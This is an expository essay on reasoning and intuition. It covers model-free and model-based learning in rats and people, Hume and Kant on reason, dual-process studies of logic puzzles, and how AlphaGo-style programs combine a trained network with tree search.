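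Later work has not removed the difficulty. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that habits grew with training when people played a game on their phones in daily life. However, the keenest players, who trained most, were more likely to remain goal-directed. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tried the companion test without success in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn of the opposite mistake. If the treatment doesn't really spoil the outcome, people may keep pressing because they still want more sweets, and researchers will mistake this goal-directed action for a habit.

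### Stored values and computed values

Daw, Niv and Dayan expressed the distinction mathematically, using reinforcement learning theory. In their account, habits and goal-directed actions both depend on an estimate of how much reward an action will eventually bring, but the two systems calculate this estimate differently. Q(s, a) denotes the estimate for taking action a in situation, or state, s.

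A model-free learner stores Q and corrects it after each experience. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* gives a standard rule of this kind, which in its simplest form is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α δ, with δ = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here r is the reward immediately after the action, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the learner takes there. The prediction error δ is the total reward the learner now expects minus what it expected before. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each error changes the stored value. If the trial ends after the action, Q(s′, a′) is zero.

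A model-based learner stores a model of what leads to what, and works out Q when it needs it:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′).

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and "max" means the value of the best action available in each. A final state has no further actions, so its value is R(s), the reward it brings. This learner updates the model. In a simple version, after each step it replaces T with T + η(1 − T) for the state that followed, and with T − ηT for the states that didn't. In a final state it replaces R with R + η(r − R). The learning rate η plays the same role as α.

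Suppose a trained rat values a sucrose pellet at 1. Pressing the lever delivers a pellet to a tray, and the rat gets it by putting its head into the tray. A model-free learner has stored a value close to 1 for pressing. Becoming ill away from the lever doesn't change that value, because the rule changes Q only for actions the animal takes. A model-based learner lowers R for the pellet from 1 to 0 after the illness, so when it next sees the lever, it computes a value of 0 for pressing and stops pressing.

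Storing values saves computation. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, note that a program that saves time by following only some branches, as in the drive home, may miss a prize or a trap. They propose that the brain uses whichever estimate, stored or model-based, is less uncertain. Early in training, the model-based estimate is better because a single discovery about the food immediately affects the value of every action that leads to it, whereas stored values change one step at a time, working back from the food. With long experience, the stored values become accurate too, while each step of a search adds some error.

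In simulations, this produced the main results with rats. Stored values eventually controlled lever pressing, which is two steps from the food, but not entry to the food tray, which is one step away. With two actions and two foods, the simulated rats had less experience with each, so the model-based estimate stayed less uncertain than the stored values. The simulations are limited as a test of the theory, because Daw and colleagues knew which results they had to reproduce and assumed that error accumulates during search. But the theory also makes a risky prediction. In the theory, tasting the spoiled food reduces the uncertainty of the model-based estimate, so rats whose habit system is disabled should stop pressing even if they haven't tasted the spoiled food.

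### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which the two ways of learning lead to different choices. On each trial, a person chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to state X 70% of the time and to state Y 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each state offers two further symbols, each with its own probability of paying money, which drifts slowly between 0.25 and 0.75.

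Suppose a person values A and B at 0.5 each, and in both X and Y values one symbol at 0.5 and the other at 0.25. The person chooses A, lands in Y, which is unusual after A, picks the higher-valued symbol there and wins, so r = 1. Let α be 0.5. Both learners raise the value of that symbol from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75.

They differ over what this means for A and B. The model-free learner also credits the first choice with a fraction λ of the second-stage error. If λ = 1, A rises to 0.75 as well, B stays at 0.5, and the learner repeats A. The model-based learner uses the probabilities:

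Q(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Q(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It switches to B, which it did not choose last time, because B is the better way to get back to Y. The other cases work out similarly:

| After choosing A | Model-free: A, B | Next choice | Model-based: A, B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (common), win | 0.75, 0.5 | A | 0.675, 0.575 | A |
| X (common), no win | 0.25, 0.5 | B | 0.325, 0.425 | B |
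| Y (rare), win | 0.75, 0.5 | A | 0.575, 0.675 | B |
| Y (rare), no win | 0.25, 0.5 | B | 0.425, 0.325 | A |

The two learners therefore behave differently only after rare transitions. Seventeen adults did 201 trials each, and as a group they showed signs of both kinds of learning. They were more likely to repeat a first choice that had ended in a win, and the effect of winning also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. When Daw and colleagues fitted a weighted mixture of the two learners to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based.

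The mixture need not come from two separate systems. Brain scans taken during the task showed that the signal in the striatum that researchers usually attribute to model-free learning reflected both kinds of value, in proportions that matched each person's choices. Daw and colleagues suggest that a planning system may train the habit system, which would then store the results of planning and act on them without further planning.

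Critics have gone further and questioned whether the model-free signature reflects model-free learning. One rival explanation, named in the title of *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, is that a person might treat "A, then the left-hand symbol" as a single unit and repeat all of it, including A, after a win. A person might also wrongly believe that the first choice itself affects the payout. Repeating A after any win would make sense under that mistaken model, but the analysis would count it as model-free.

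The task also gives people little reason to plan, as *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes. If the best symbol in X pays 60% of the time and the best in Y pays 50%, choosing A wins 57% of the time and choosing B 53%. A low model-based weight may therefore reflect a reasonable decision not to plan.

Results from the two-step task also agree poorly with those from the devaluation test. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which people who made more model-based choices in the two-step task adjusted better to devaluation, as the theory predicts, but the amount of model-free learning made no difference. In the phone-game study, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour. There is therefore fairly good evidence that goal-directed behaviour in people is model-based, but little evidence that their habits are model-free learning.

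### Habits need reward, and planning does not need logic

A rat that stops pressing a lever for spoiled food meets the strictest definition of goal-directed behaviour in use, although it has no formal logic. It combines two pieces of knowledge, and we could write the result as an argument: pressing brings pellets, pellets are bad, so pressing is not worth doing. But the formula for model-based values contains no rules of deduction. It multiplies probabilities by values and adds the results, so its answer can be right on average but wrong in a particular case. If reason means adapting actions to their outcomes, then it does not require logic.

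The model-free rule learns habits from reward, r, so a model-free learner that never received a reward would have nothing to store. This makes the popular claim that the fast, automatic side of the mind is the product of passive learning less accurate for habits. The planner's model can develop without reward. Rats that have wandered through a maze with no food in it can find food there quickly once an experimenter puts some in, an effect psychologists call latent learning. Wandering isn't passive, because the rat chooses where to go, but an animal could in principle learn some of the same links by watching another. So in this case the slow, deliberate side is the one that uses learning without reward.

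Intuition includes more than habits, however. The infants who picked out words from a stream of syllables received no reward and formed no habit of action. A fire commander who recognises a kitchen fire thinks of a usual response together with what it should achieve. He would presumably drop that response if the house turned out to be empty and due for demolition, which would make his choice goal-directed as well as fast and intuitive.

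Habits also have a purpose in some sense. Daw and colleagues write that the habitual and goal-directed systems in their model "are pursuing identical rational ends", since both estimate the same future reward.

### Hume, Kant and the value of the pellet

In all these experiments, something other than reasoning determines what the outcome is worth. The rat stops valuing sucrose because lithium chloride makes it feel sick, not because it concludes that sucrose is bad. David Hume thought the same was true of people. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He argued that reason can compare ideas, as in mathematics, and discover causes and effects, but that neither moves anyone to act. Learning that a road leads to a cliff changes where people walk only because they already want to avoid falling.

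Hume added that a desire can't be true or false, because it doesn't represent anything as being so. It can be unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. He concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. In the formula, reason supplies T and works out Q, while R comes from elsewhere.

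Immanuel Kant agreed that much reasoning is about means, but denied that all of it is. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagined a man who needs money and considers borrowing it with a promise to repay that he knows he can't keep. The plan may serve his desire, but Kant asked whether the man could will that everyone in need do the same. If they did, nobody would believe such promises, and the plan would be impossible. Kant concluded that reason rules out the plan, whatever the man wants. He also held that reason sets an end of its own, which is never to treat people merely as means.

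A follower of Hume will ask why the man should care whether everyone could act as he does. The argument will move him only if he does care, and then a desire to be fair or consistent is what motivates him. A good reply from Kant's side is that Hume's account needs a standard too. Suppose a woman wants to get home, knows that the only way is over the bridge, and has no conflicting wish, but stays where she is. She seems to be making a mistake in reasoning, even though all her beliefs may be true. If reason can require people to take the means to their ends, it does more than identify causes and effects, and it is less obvious that it must stop there. This reply shows that reason may have some authority over conduct, but not that it can determine which ends people should have.

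Outcome devaluation can show that an action depends on the current value of its outcome, but it can't be used to decide between Hume and Kant, because both expect an action to change when its end does. Suppose somebody reads an argument against eating meat and stops ordering it the same day. The test would correctly classify the ordering as goal-directed. A Kantian could say that reasoning led the person to reject an end. A Humean could answer that the argument only led the person to connect meat with animal suffering, which they already minded. Both would predict the same change in what the person orders.

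The devalued coins in de Wit's experiment are an easier case. Participants learned from instructions, rather than through illness or a full stomach, that some coins now lost them points, and they stopped responding for those coins. They still wanted points, because the highest scorers won cinema tickets. The instructions changed their view of the means but not their end, so Hume's account covers the case completely.

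### Reasoning about what is true

Much reasoning does not aim at action. Someone may work out whether a number is prime, or what killed the dinosaurs, with no plan that depends on the answer. A defender of the claim that reason is goal-directed could say that this person still has a goal, the truth. The devaluation test is more useful here than in the dispute between Hume and Kant, as long as we apply it separately to the activity of reasoning and to its conclusion.

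Reasoning can be a goal-directed activity. A customer adding up a restaurant bill, for example, will probably stop if the waiter says the meal is free. But the appeal of a conclusion should not influence whether she accepts it. If a friend offers her £100 to believe that the bill is lower than it is, she may say she believes it, but the offer gives her no reason to think it true. When the appeal of a conclusion does influence whether someone accepts it, people call that wishful thinking.

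A well-formed belief is not goal-directed by the definition that psychologists apply to rats, and it would be worse if it were. Even reasoning in the service of a goal depends on beliefs that the goal must not influence. A model-based learner, for example, has to keep its estimate of where actions lead (T) independent of how rewarding the outcomes are (R). If it raised its estimate of the probability of reaching food whenever it was hungry, it would keep choosing routes that didn't lead there.

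## Logic problems answered twice: does reasoning correct intuition?

Even without wishful thinking, people can reach a wrong conclusion because the first answer that comes to mind can mislead them. Psychologists study this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

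Most people think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, which gives 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05.

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. An online essay, *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, cites a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which 32% of people got this right.

The usual explanation is that intuition supplies 10 cents, and that people reach 5 cents only if they then think slowly and carefully enough to correct themselves, an effort most avoid. This fits the finding in *Slower is not always better* that people who answered correctly took longer than people who answered 10 cents. But the slower people may have started on the algebra straight away, without thinking of 10 cents first.

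### A first answer in three seconds

In 2011, Valerie Thompson and her colleagues tested this more directly. They asked people for the first answer that came to mind, then showed them the same problem again and let them think for as long as they liked. If the usual explanation is right and reasoning corrects intuition, most people who end with the correct answer should have started with a wrong one.

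Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, made it harder to think before the first answer. They used two kinds of puzzle. In one, a person drawn at random from a group of 995 engineers and five boxers is strong, and participants must say whether that person is more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. The tempting answer, "boxer", is the better one only if strong people are more than 995/5 = 199 times as common among boxers as among engineers. The other puzzles were syllogisms, such as "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, since cats also need water and aren't flowers.

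Bago and De Neys ran four experiments, with 101, 104, 99 and 115 people. In the first, they only told people to answer quickly. In the second, they allowed three seconds, which is about how long a separate group had needed just to read a problem and click on an answer. In the third, people had to remember a pattern of four dots while they gave their first answer, which kept their working memory busy. The fourth combined the deadline with the dots, and people had to keep remembering the dots until they had given their final answer.

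On the puzzles where the tempting answer was wrong, the averages over the four experiments were:

| First answer, final answer | Engineers and boxers | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong, right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Right, wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

People often kept a wrong answer, as the usual explanation predicts, but they rarely corrected one. About 75% of the right final answers had been right from the start (30.0/(30.0 + 10.1)). For syllogisms the figure was about 88%. Neither the deadline nor the dots made right first answers less common.

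Each puzzle had only two possible answers, so some of the right first answers must have been lucky. Bago and De Neys argue that guessing alone doesn't explain them, based on control puzzles in which the tempting answer was correct, for instance with 995 boxers and five engineers. Someone who always follows the stereotype gets 0% of the original puzzles and 100% of the controls right, while someone who always guesses gets about 50% of each, so the two scores add up to about 100 for any mixture of these strategies. On the puzzles with two professions, people's first answers were right 33.2% of the time for the originals and 92.8% for the controls, which adds up to 126. For syllogisms the total was about 123.

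The simplest explanation of the excess is that about a quarter of the first answers came from people who responded to the numbers or to the form of the argument. On that estimate, about a fifth of the right first answers about professions and half of those to the syllogisms were lucky guesses. The 88% is therefore too high as a measure of how often people intuited the right answer to a syllogism, but guessing can't explain the whole result.

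Bago and De Neys (2019) report seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem in *The Smart System 1*. Many of the people who answered correctly after thinking had already given the right answer under time pressure and mental load. Bago and De Neys suggest that such people deliberate to check an answer they already have.

Researchers disagree about how often correct answers are intuitive. Meyer and Frederick (2023) doubt that most correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem are. Byrd, in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, reports that when people thought aloud, the rate of correct answers without reflection ranged from about 20% to 80%, with the higher rates coming from the bat-and-ball problem. Deliberation also improves accuracy somewhat. *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* describes one of the largest studies of such puzzles, in which limits on people's thinking reduced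 accuracy from 62% to 52%. A deadline cannot prove that an answer was purely intuitive, because no theory specifies how many seconds deliberation takes.

De Neys also points out that the usual explanation is circular, because a person could notice that 10 cents conflicts with the result of slow reasoning only after reasoning slowly. The circularity disappears if intuition can suggest both answers, because the conflict between them can then prompt the person to stop and think. In several experiments, people who gave the tempting wrong answer were slower and less confident than people who answered a control puzzle, which suggests that they sensed a conflict. Other experiments did not find these differences.

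### Intuitions that agree with logic

Psychologists call a quick judgement made without deliberation a logical intuition if it agrees with the rules of logic or probability. The name is ambiguous, because a judgement can agree with a rule without coming from it. A person who always picks the larger group will correctly choose "engineer" without understanding how to combine group size with a description. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* notes that studies with less extreme group sizes, such as 700 and 300, have given inconsistent results.

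Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, tested whether validity or a surface feature produces these intuitions. Earlier experimenters had asked people to ignore logic and say only how believable a conclusion was, yet people still found the same conclusion more believable at the end of a valid argument. For example:

- If John is hungry, he has eaten too little. John is hungry. So he has eaten too little.
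- If John is hungry, he has eaten too much. John is hungry. So he has eaten too little.

The first argument is valid and the second isn't, but the first also has a conclusion that repeats part of its opening premise. To separate the two features, Ghasemi and colleagues included arguments such as "If John is hungry, he has eaten too little. He has eaten too little. So he is hungry." This conclusion also repeats part of the opening premise, but the argument is invalid, since John may have lost his appetite. In their first experiment, 202 students judged 64 arguments, some before and some after a short course in logic. Students found a conclusion more believable when it repeated part of the opening premise, even when the argument was invalid.

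The course taught students to reject many of the invalid but matching arguments when they judged logic, but it made almost no difference when they judged believability. In a second experiment, validity had a somewhat larger effect than matching alone, so logic may contribute a little. Still, Ghasemi and colleagues conclude that "genuine logical intuition is rare at best".

If they are right, most of these intuitions are a very good fit for the idea that intuition is pattern detection. The person detects a pattern in the words or numbers that valid arguments happen to have more often than invalid ones. Their result doesn't settle the question for the bat-and-ball problem, where matching words can't produce the answer of 5 cents.

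Some of the patterns probably come from earlier reasoning. PsyPost's *The developing teenage brain* reports that pupils' quick answers to probability problems improved slightly by the end of school, after years of practice with fractions. Short explanations of the bat and ball and similar puzzles have also improved the answers adults give under time pressure. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* describes the same experience with another puzzle, in which lily pads double in area every day until they cover a lake. After enough practice with exponential growth, its author finds it obviously wrong that the second half of the lake should take as long to cover as the first, but still thinks of 10 cents every time in the bat and ball problem.

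### When thinking again doesn't help

People may also stop and think without improving their answer. Meyer and Frederick tried many ways of making people reflect in 59 studies with more than 72,000 participants, mostly using the bat-and-ball problem. According to Byrd, nearly half of the online participants still answered 10 cents after the researchers told them it was wrong. Many kept their answer even when simple arithmetic contradicted it.

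Checking the 10-cent answer takes one subtraction. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat $1.00, the difference is 90 cents, not the required $1.00. Almost any adult can do this subtraction, so people who keep the wrong answer either don't do it or don't see what it means for their answer. Meyer and Frederick suggest that intuition can override or corrupt deliberate thought. On that view, some people who fail the puzzle do make the effort to think, but their first answer influences their reasoning.

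### Four cards

Peter Wason devised a simpler-looking puzzle in the 1960s that most people also get wrong. Four cards show A, L, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

The answer is the A and the 7. Only a card with an A and a number other than 3 breaks the rule, and either of these cards could be one. The 3 can't break the rule, since the rule allows any letter to go with a 3. People tend to choose the A and the 3.

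Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, found that 9% of students who worked alone chose the right pair of cards. Even a right answer may not come from logic. If the rule is changed to "if there is an A, there is *not* a 3", people still tend to choose the A and the 3, which are now correct, apparently because the rule mentions them.

Familiar content can make a logic problem much easier. Griggs and Cox (1982) asked students in Florida to imagine that they were police officers enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Four cards, each representing a drinker, showed "beer", "Coke", "22" and "16". Nearly three-quarters of the students correctly chose the "beer" and "16" cards, but none solved a version with letters and numbers. The two versions have the same logical form, so a person who only applied a rule of logic should do equally well on both.

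But the two tasks aren't quite the same. A police officer takes the rule for granted and looks for people who break it, whereas a person with Wason's cards has to find out whether the rule is true. The improvement may therefore come partly from the clearer purpose and not just from the familiar subject.

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that choosing the 3 can be sensible if people treat the puzzle as a question about probability. Suppose the four cards come from a large pack in which 1% of cards have an A and 2% have a 3. If the rule holds, every A has a 3 on its back, so half of the 3s have an A. If letters and numbers are unrelated, only 1% of the 3s do. Turning over a 3 is therefore quite informative. A person usually learns very little from turning over a 7, because it has an A on its back in only 1% of cases if letters and numbers are unrelated, and never if the rule holds.

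That is a good way to investigate most rules in ordinary life. Someone who wants to know whether a food causes a rash will ask people with a rash what they ate before asking everybody without one. Choosing the 3 is still the wrong answer to Wason's question, which is only about the four cards and requires certainty. But because the same approach works well in ordinary life, there is reason to doubt that people who choose the 3 are being irrational, and therefore to doubt that good reasoning is always deductive logic.

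### Reasoning as a way to argue

Groups do far better than individuals on Wason's task. When Moshman and Geil had students discuss it in groups of five or six, 75% of the groups chose the right cards, including some groups in which no member had chosen them beforehand. So the students can't simply have lacked the ability to see why the 7 matters.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think this shows what reasoning is for. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) and *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they propose that it evolved mainly to help people justify themselves and persuade others, and to help listeners decide whom to believe. They also regard reasoning as a kind of intuition, specifically intuition about reasons. A person considers a claim and a possible reason for it, and intuitively judges whether the reason is good. They can then look for a reason for that reason, and so build a chain of steps.

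Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 why even a proof needs something like this. Suppose a pupil accepts that every multiple of four is even and that 12 is a multiple of four, but doesn't accept that 12 is even. The teacher can add the premise that if those two statements are true, 12 is even. The pupil may accept that too and still ask why the conclusion follows. Adding more premises won't help, because at some point the pupil has to see for themselves that the step is valid.

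If reasoning is for argument, people should be biased and lazy when they produce reasons, since they want to defend a view and can wait for objections before working harder. They should be more demanding when they judge other people's reasons, because bad arguments can mislead them. Trouche and colleagues tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). People solved logic problems and explained their answers, then judged what they thought were other people's explanations. One of these was their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own explanation, and they were more likely to do so if their original answer had been wrong.

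This is good evidence that people judge reasons more strictly when they believe someone else produced them, but weaker evidence about how reasoning evolved. A general ability to reason would also work better in groups, because people can catch one another's mistakes, and the selection task has an answer that one member can easily demonstrate to the rest. Meyer and Frederick's results are also a problem for the theory. If people are good at judging arguments that contradict them, more of them should give up the answer of 10 cents when they see the arithmetic. Mercier and Sperber could reply that reading a line of arithmetic on a screen is much less effective than arguing with a person who can respond.

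Solitary reasoning is a more serious problem for Mercier and Sperber's theory. The fire commander who imagined lifting a woman from a road sign rejected several of his own ideas, though he had nobody to persuade. Mercier and Sperber could reply that he was imagining, not reasoning in their sense, because he pictured events and did not weigh reasons. But then their theory leaves out much of the planning that people usually call reason. Someone could accept that argument improves reasoning, and that intuitions about reasons are essential to reasoning, without accepting that reasoning evolved for argument.

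### Analogy machines

Geoffrey Hinton gives reasoning an even smaller role, describing people as analogy machines with a thin layer of reasoning on top. In one of his examples, people must choose whether to call all cats female and all dogs male, or the reverse. Many people in his culture find the first choice more natural, although no argument leads to it. Hinton thinks they respond to a resemblance between what they associate with cats and with women. He believes most thinking works like this, and that people reason in explicit steps mainly for tasks such as mathematics, or to check what analogy suggests.

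In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) disputes a related remark by Hinton, that a chatbot can become very good at predicting the next word only if it understands what people are saying. Gelman says he does much of his own work without much understanding. In a research meeting, a colleague's problem reminds him of another one, and he says something useful about it. At other times he has to stop, concentrate and work through the logic. He compares these two ways of working to jogging and running, and thinks Hinton overlooks the difference.

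The distinction also bears on Hinton's view of people but does not refute it. Hinton allows for a layer of reasoning, so he and Gelman could agree that there are two kinds of thinking and disagree about how much of each people do. Gelman relies on how thinking feels to him, which is weak evidence about how it works. One reader of his post asked whether careful logic might also be association that merely feels different. Bob Carpenter, a colleague, recalled Herbert Simon's theory that people learn by combining the steps of a logical chain until they can use the result by association. If so, Gelman's effortless suggestions contain a good deal of past reasoning, and reasoning plays a larger part in thinking than it appears to.

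### One kind of thinking or two

Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009) that psychologists had not shown that there are two systems. They relied partly on the alignment problem, which is that speed, effort and awareness often don't go together. If they did, people who quickly think of 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem would do so unconsciously, but according to Byrd they can often explain that they subtracted $1.00 from $1.10. Speed, effort and awareness are also matters of degree, so a researcher who calls one task intuitive and another deliberate may only have picked two points on a scale.

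Evans and Stanovich replied that such critics attack a whole class of theories rather than any particular one. They also say that evidence from experiments, individual differences and the brain supports a distinction between two types of processing. The alignment problem doesn't affect their theory, which defines the slower type by its use of working memory and hypothetical thinking. But under that definition, nobody can tell from a fast answer alone which type of thinking produced it, and the theory no longer implies that slow thinking is logical.

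The training experiments of Ghasemi and colleagues offer better evidence of a difference than response times do. A course changed people's judgements of validity but not of believability. If people made both judgements by a single measure of how strong an argument seemed, both should have changed together. The researchers found that at least two underlying factors were needed to explain the pattern. They could not rule out that a single process uses both factors, so this is evidence of two influences on judgement but not necessarily of two systems.

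The claim that reason differs from intuition is therefore partly right, but a person can't reason without intuition. It takes intuition to think of a useful step and to see that the step follows. In the bat-and-ball problem, the rules of algebra justify going from 2x = 0.10 to x = 0.05, but the idea of calling the ball's price x doesn't come from those rules.

In the same example, each line of the algebra follows from the one before, and a person who doubts the answer can check it. Deductive logic is the right standard for that problem and for Wason's four-card problem, but it poorly describes how most people tackle them. It is also too narrow a standard for someone looking for the cause of a rash, because that person can reason well and still be wrong.

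## Go and chess programs: a trained network combined with search

In programs that play Go or chess, the trained network and the search are separate pieces of software, so engineers can switch off the search and see how well the network plays without it. Psychologists can't run a similar test on a person by removing their intuition and seeing how well they reason without it.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 moves per game. That allows about 10³⁶⁰ (250¹⁵⁰) sequences of moves, compared with about 10¹²⁴ (35⁸⁰) in chess. No computer can check them all. Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs played like strong amateurs.

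### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong human players. The network learned from 30 million positions in games on an online server. This was strictly passive learning, like learning from recorded trips in the drive-home example. On positions outside its training data, the network predicted the human's move 57% of the time. DeepMind also trained a much cruder network, which was right only 24% of the time but chose a move in two microseconds instead of three milliseconds.

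They then copied the policy network and improved the copy with reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and eventually won more than 80% of its games against the original.

Finally, the engineers trained a value network to estimate from a position who would win. Training it on complete human games failed because successive positions differ by a single stone but share one result, so the network could memorise how each game had ended. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on other games. The engineers therefore had the improved policy network play itself and took 30 million positions, each from a different game. After training on these, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

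To choose a move in a real game, AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations over many simulations. A simulation goes roughly like this:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position it has not examined.
2. The policy network gives each legal move in the new position a probability, called its prior.
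3. The value network estimates who will win. The crude network also plays the game out to the end at high speed, and the program averages the estimate and the result.
4. The program adds this average to the record of every move on the path. The value of a move is its average over all the simulations that included it.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that it has visited most often.

In the first step, the program follows whichever move has the highest score:

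score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits).

Q is the move's value so far, P is its prior, and "visits" is the number of simulations that have followed it. "Total visits" is the sum of the visits to all the moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the program explores moves other than those with the best values.

Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so 0.50 means winning about three games in four. Suppose c is 1.5 and the program has made 99 visits in all. Move A has a prior of 0.60, a value of 0.50 and 80 visits. Move B has a prior of 0.10, a value of 0.58 and 19 visits. The square root of 99 is about 9.95, so

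A: 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.60 × 9.95 / 81 = 0.61

B: 0.58 + 1.5 × 0.10 × 9.95 / 20 = 0.65

The next simulation follows B, although the network rated A six times as likely. If both values stay the same and the other moves have tiny priors, B will have about 1,180 visits after 1,600 simulations and A about 420, so the program will play B. The search can therefore override the network's initial ranking, but it may never visit a move with a low enough prior.

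The network that imitated humans worked better in the search than the copy trained further by reinforcement learning, even though the copy had beaten it. Silver and colleagues suggest that humans choose from a varied range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A network that plays better on its own can therefore be worse at suggesting moves for a search to examine.

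In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. It evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had in its match against Garry Kasparov.

### Training a network on its own searches

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network that supplies both the priors and the value. The network started with random weights and little built-in information about Go beyond the rules. The engineers also dropped the fast playouts, so the search relied on the network alone to evaluate unfinished games.

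The program played against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move. For every position, it recorded the probabilities π that the search gave to the moves, and the eventual result z, which was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The training then adjusted the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p,

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here v is the network's estimate of the result and p is the probability it gives to each move.

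In the opening 30 moves of a game, π is each move's share of the visits. In the example with moves A and B, π would be 420/1,600 = 0.26 for A and 0.74 for B, whereas the network had given them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10. The second term of the formula is 1.84 with the network's old probabilities and falls to 0.57 if the network learns to match the search. The network will then give B the higher probability in later positions like this one before any search, and the next search can start from these better probabilities.

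After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and won all of them. It used search from its first training game, when its network was still untrained, and the network developed its intuition, or quick judgements, by learning from the results of that search. This is the reverse of the popular story, in which a machine first acquires intuition and engineers later add reasoning.

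### The same network with and without search

Silver and colleagues trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and measured its strength on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead is expected to win about 75% of games. With five seconds of search per move, the program's rating was 5,185. When it played the network's most probable move without searching, its rating was 3,055.

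Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. This figure depends on results against players of intermediate strength, and nobody can play enough games to check it directly. The network alone was still very good. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which used search on 176 graphics processors, had a rating of 3,144. By the Elo formula, the later network would win about 37% of its games against that version without looking ahead.

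The gap is smaller in chess. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same type. Each program played both with its policy network alone and with a search of 400 simulations per move.

| Program | Policy network alone | With search | Difference |
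|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |

Go and chess ratings are on separate scales, but a given difference in points means the same on both. Part of the contrast may come from the amount of search. A smaller version of AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, so five seconds would allow far more than 400 simulations.

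These differences do not measure the effect of search alone, because the network guides the search. The reinforcement-trained policy network from the first AlphaGo, playing without search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Recognition alone can therefore beat extensive search that has little recognition to guide it, and combining recognition with search is much stronger than using either alone.

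The search is model-based in the sense used for rats, since the program uses the rules to work out where each move leads. But only part of the search would respond to a new goal. Suppose an engineer wanted AlphaGo Zero to win by as many points as possible. The program could calculate the margin in lines of play that reached the end of the game, but in all the others it would depend on a value the network had learned for the old goal of simply winning.

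### How much search more training can replace

A network that has trained for longer needs less search to play equally well. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and tested networks for the 9 × 9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions.

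Using ten times as much computing in training reduced the computing needed during play by a factor of about 15, for the same playing strength. For example, if a program needs to search 450 positions per move, a network of the same size with ten times the training would need about 30 to play equally well. With a hundred times the training, it would need about two. Once the program searches only one position per move, more training can't reduce the search further.

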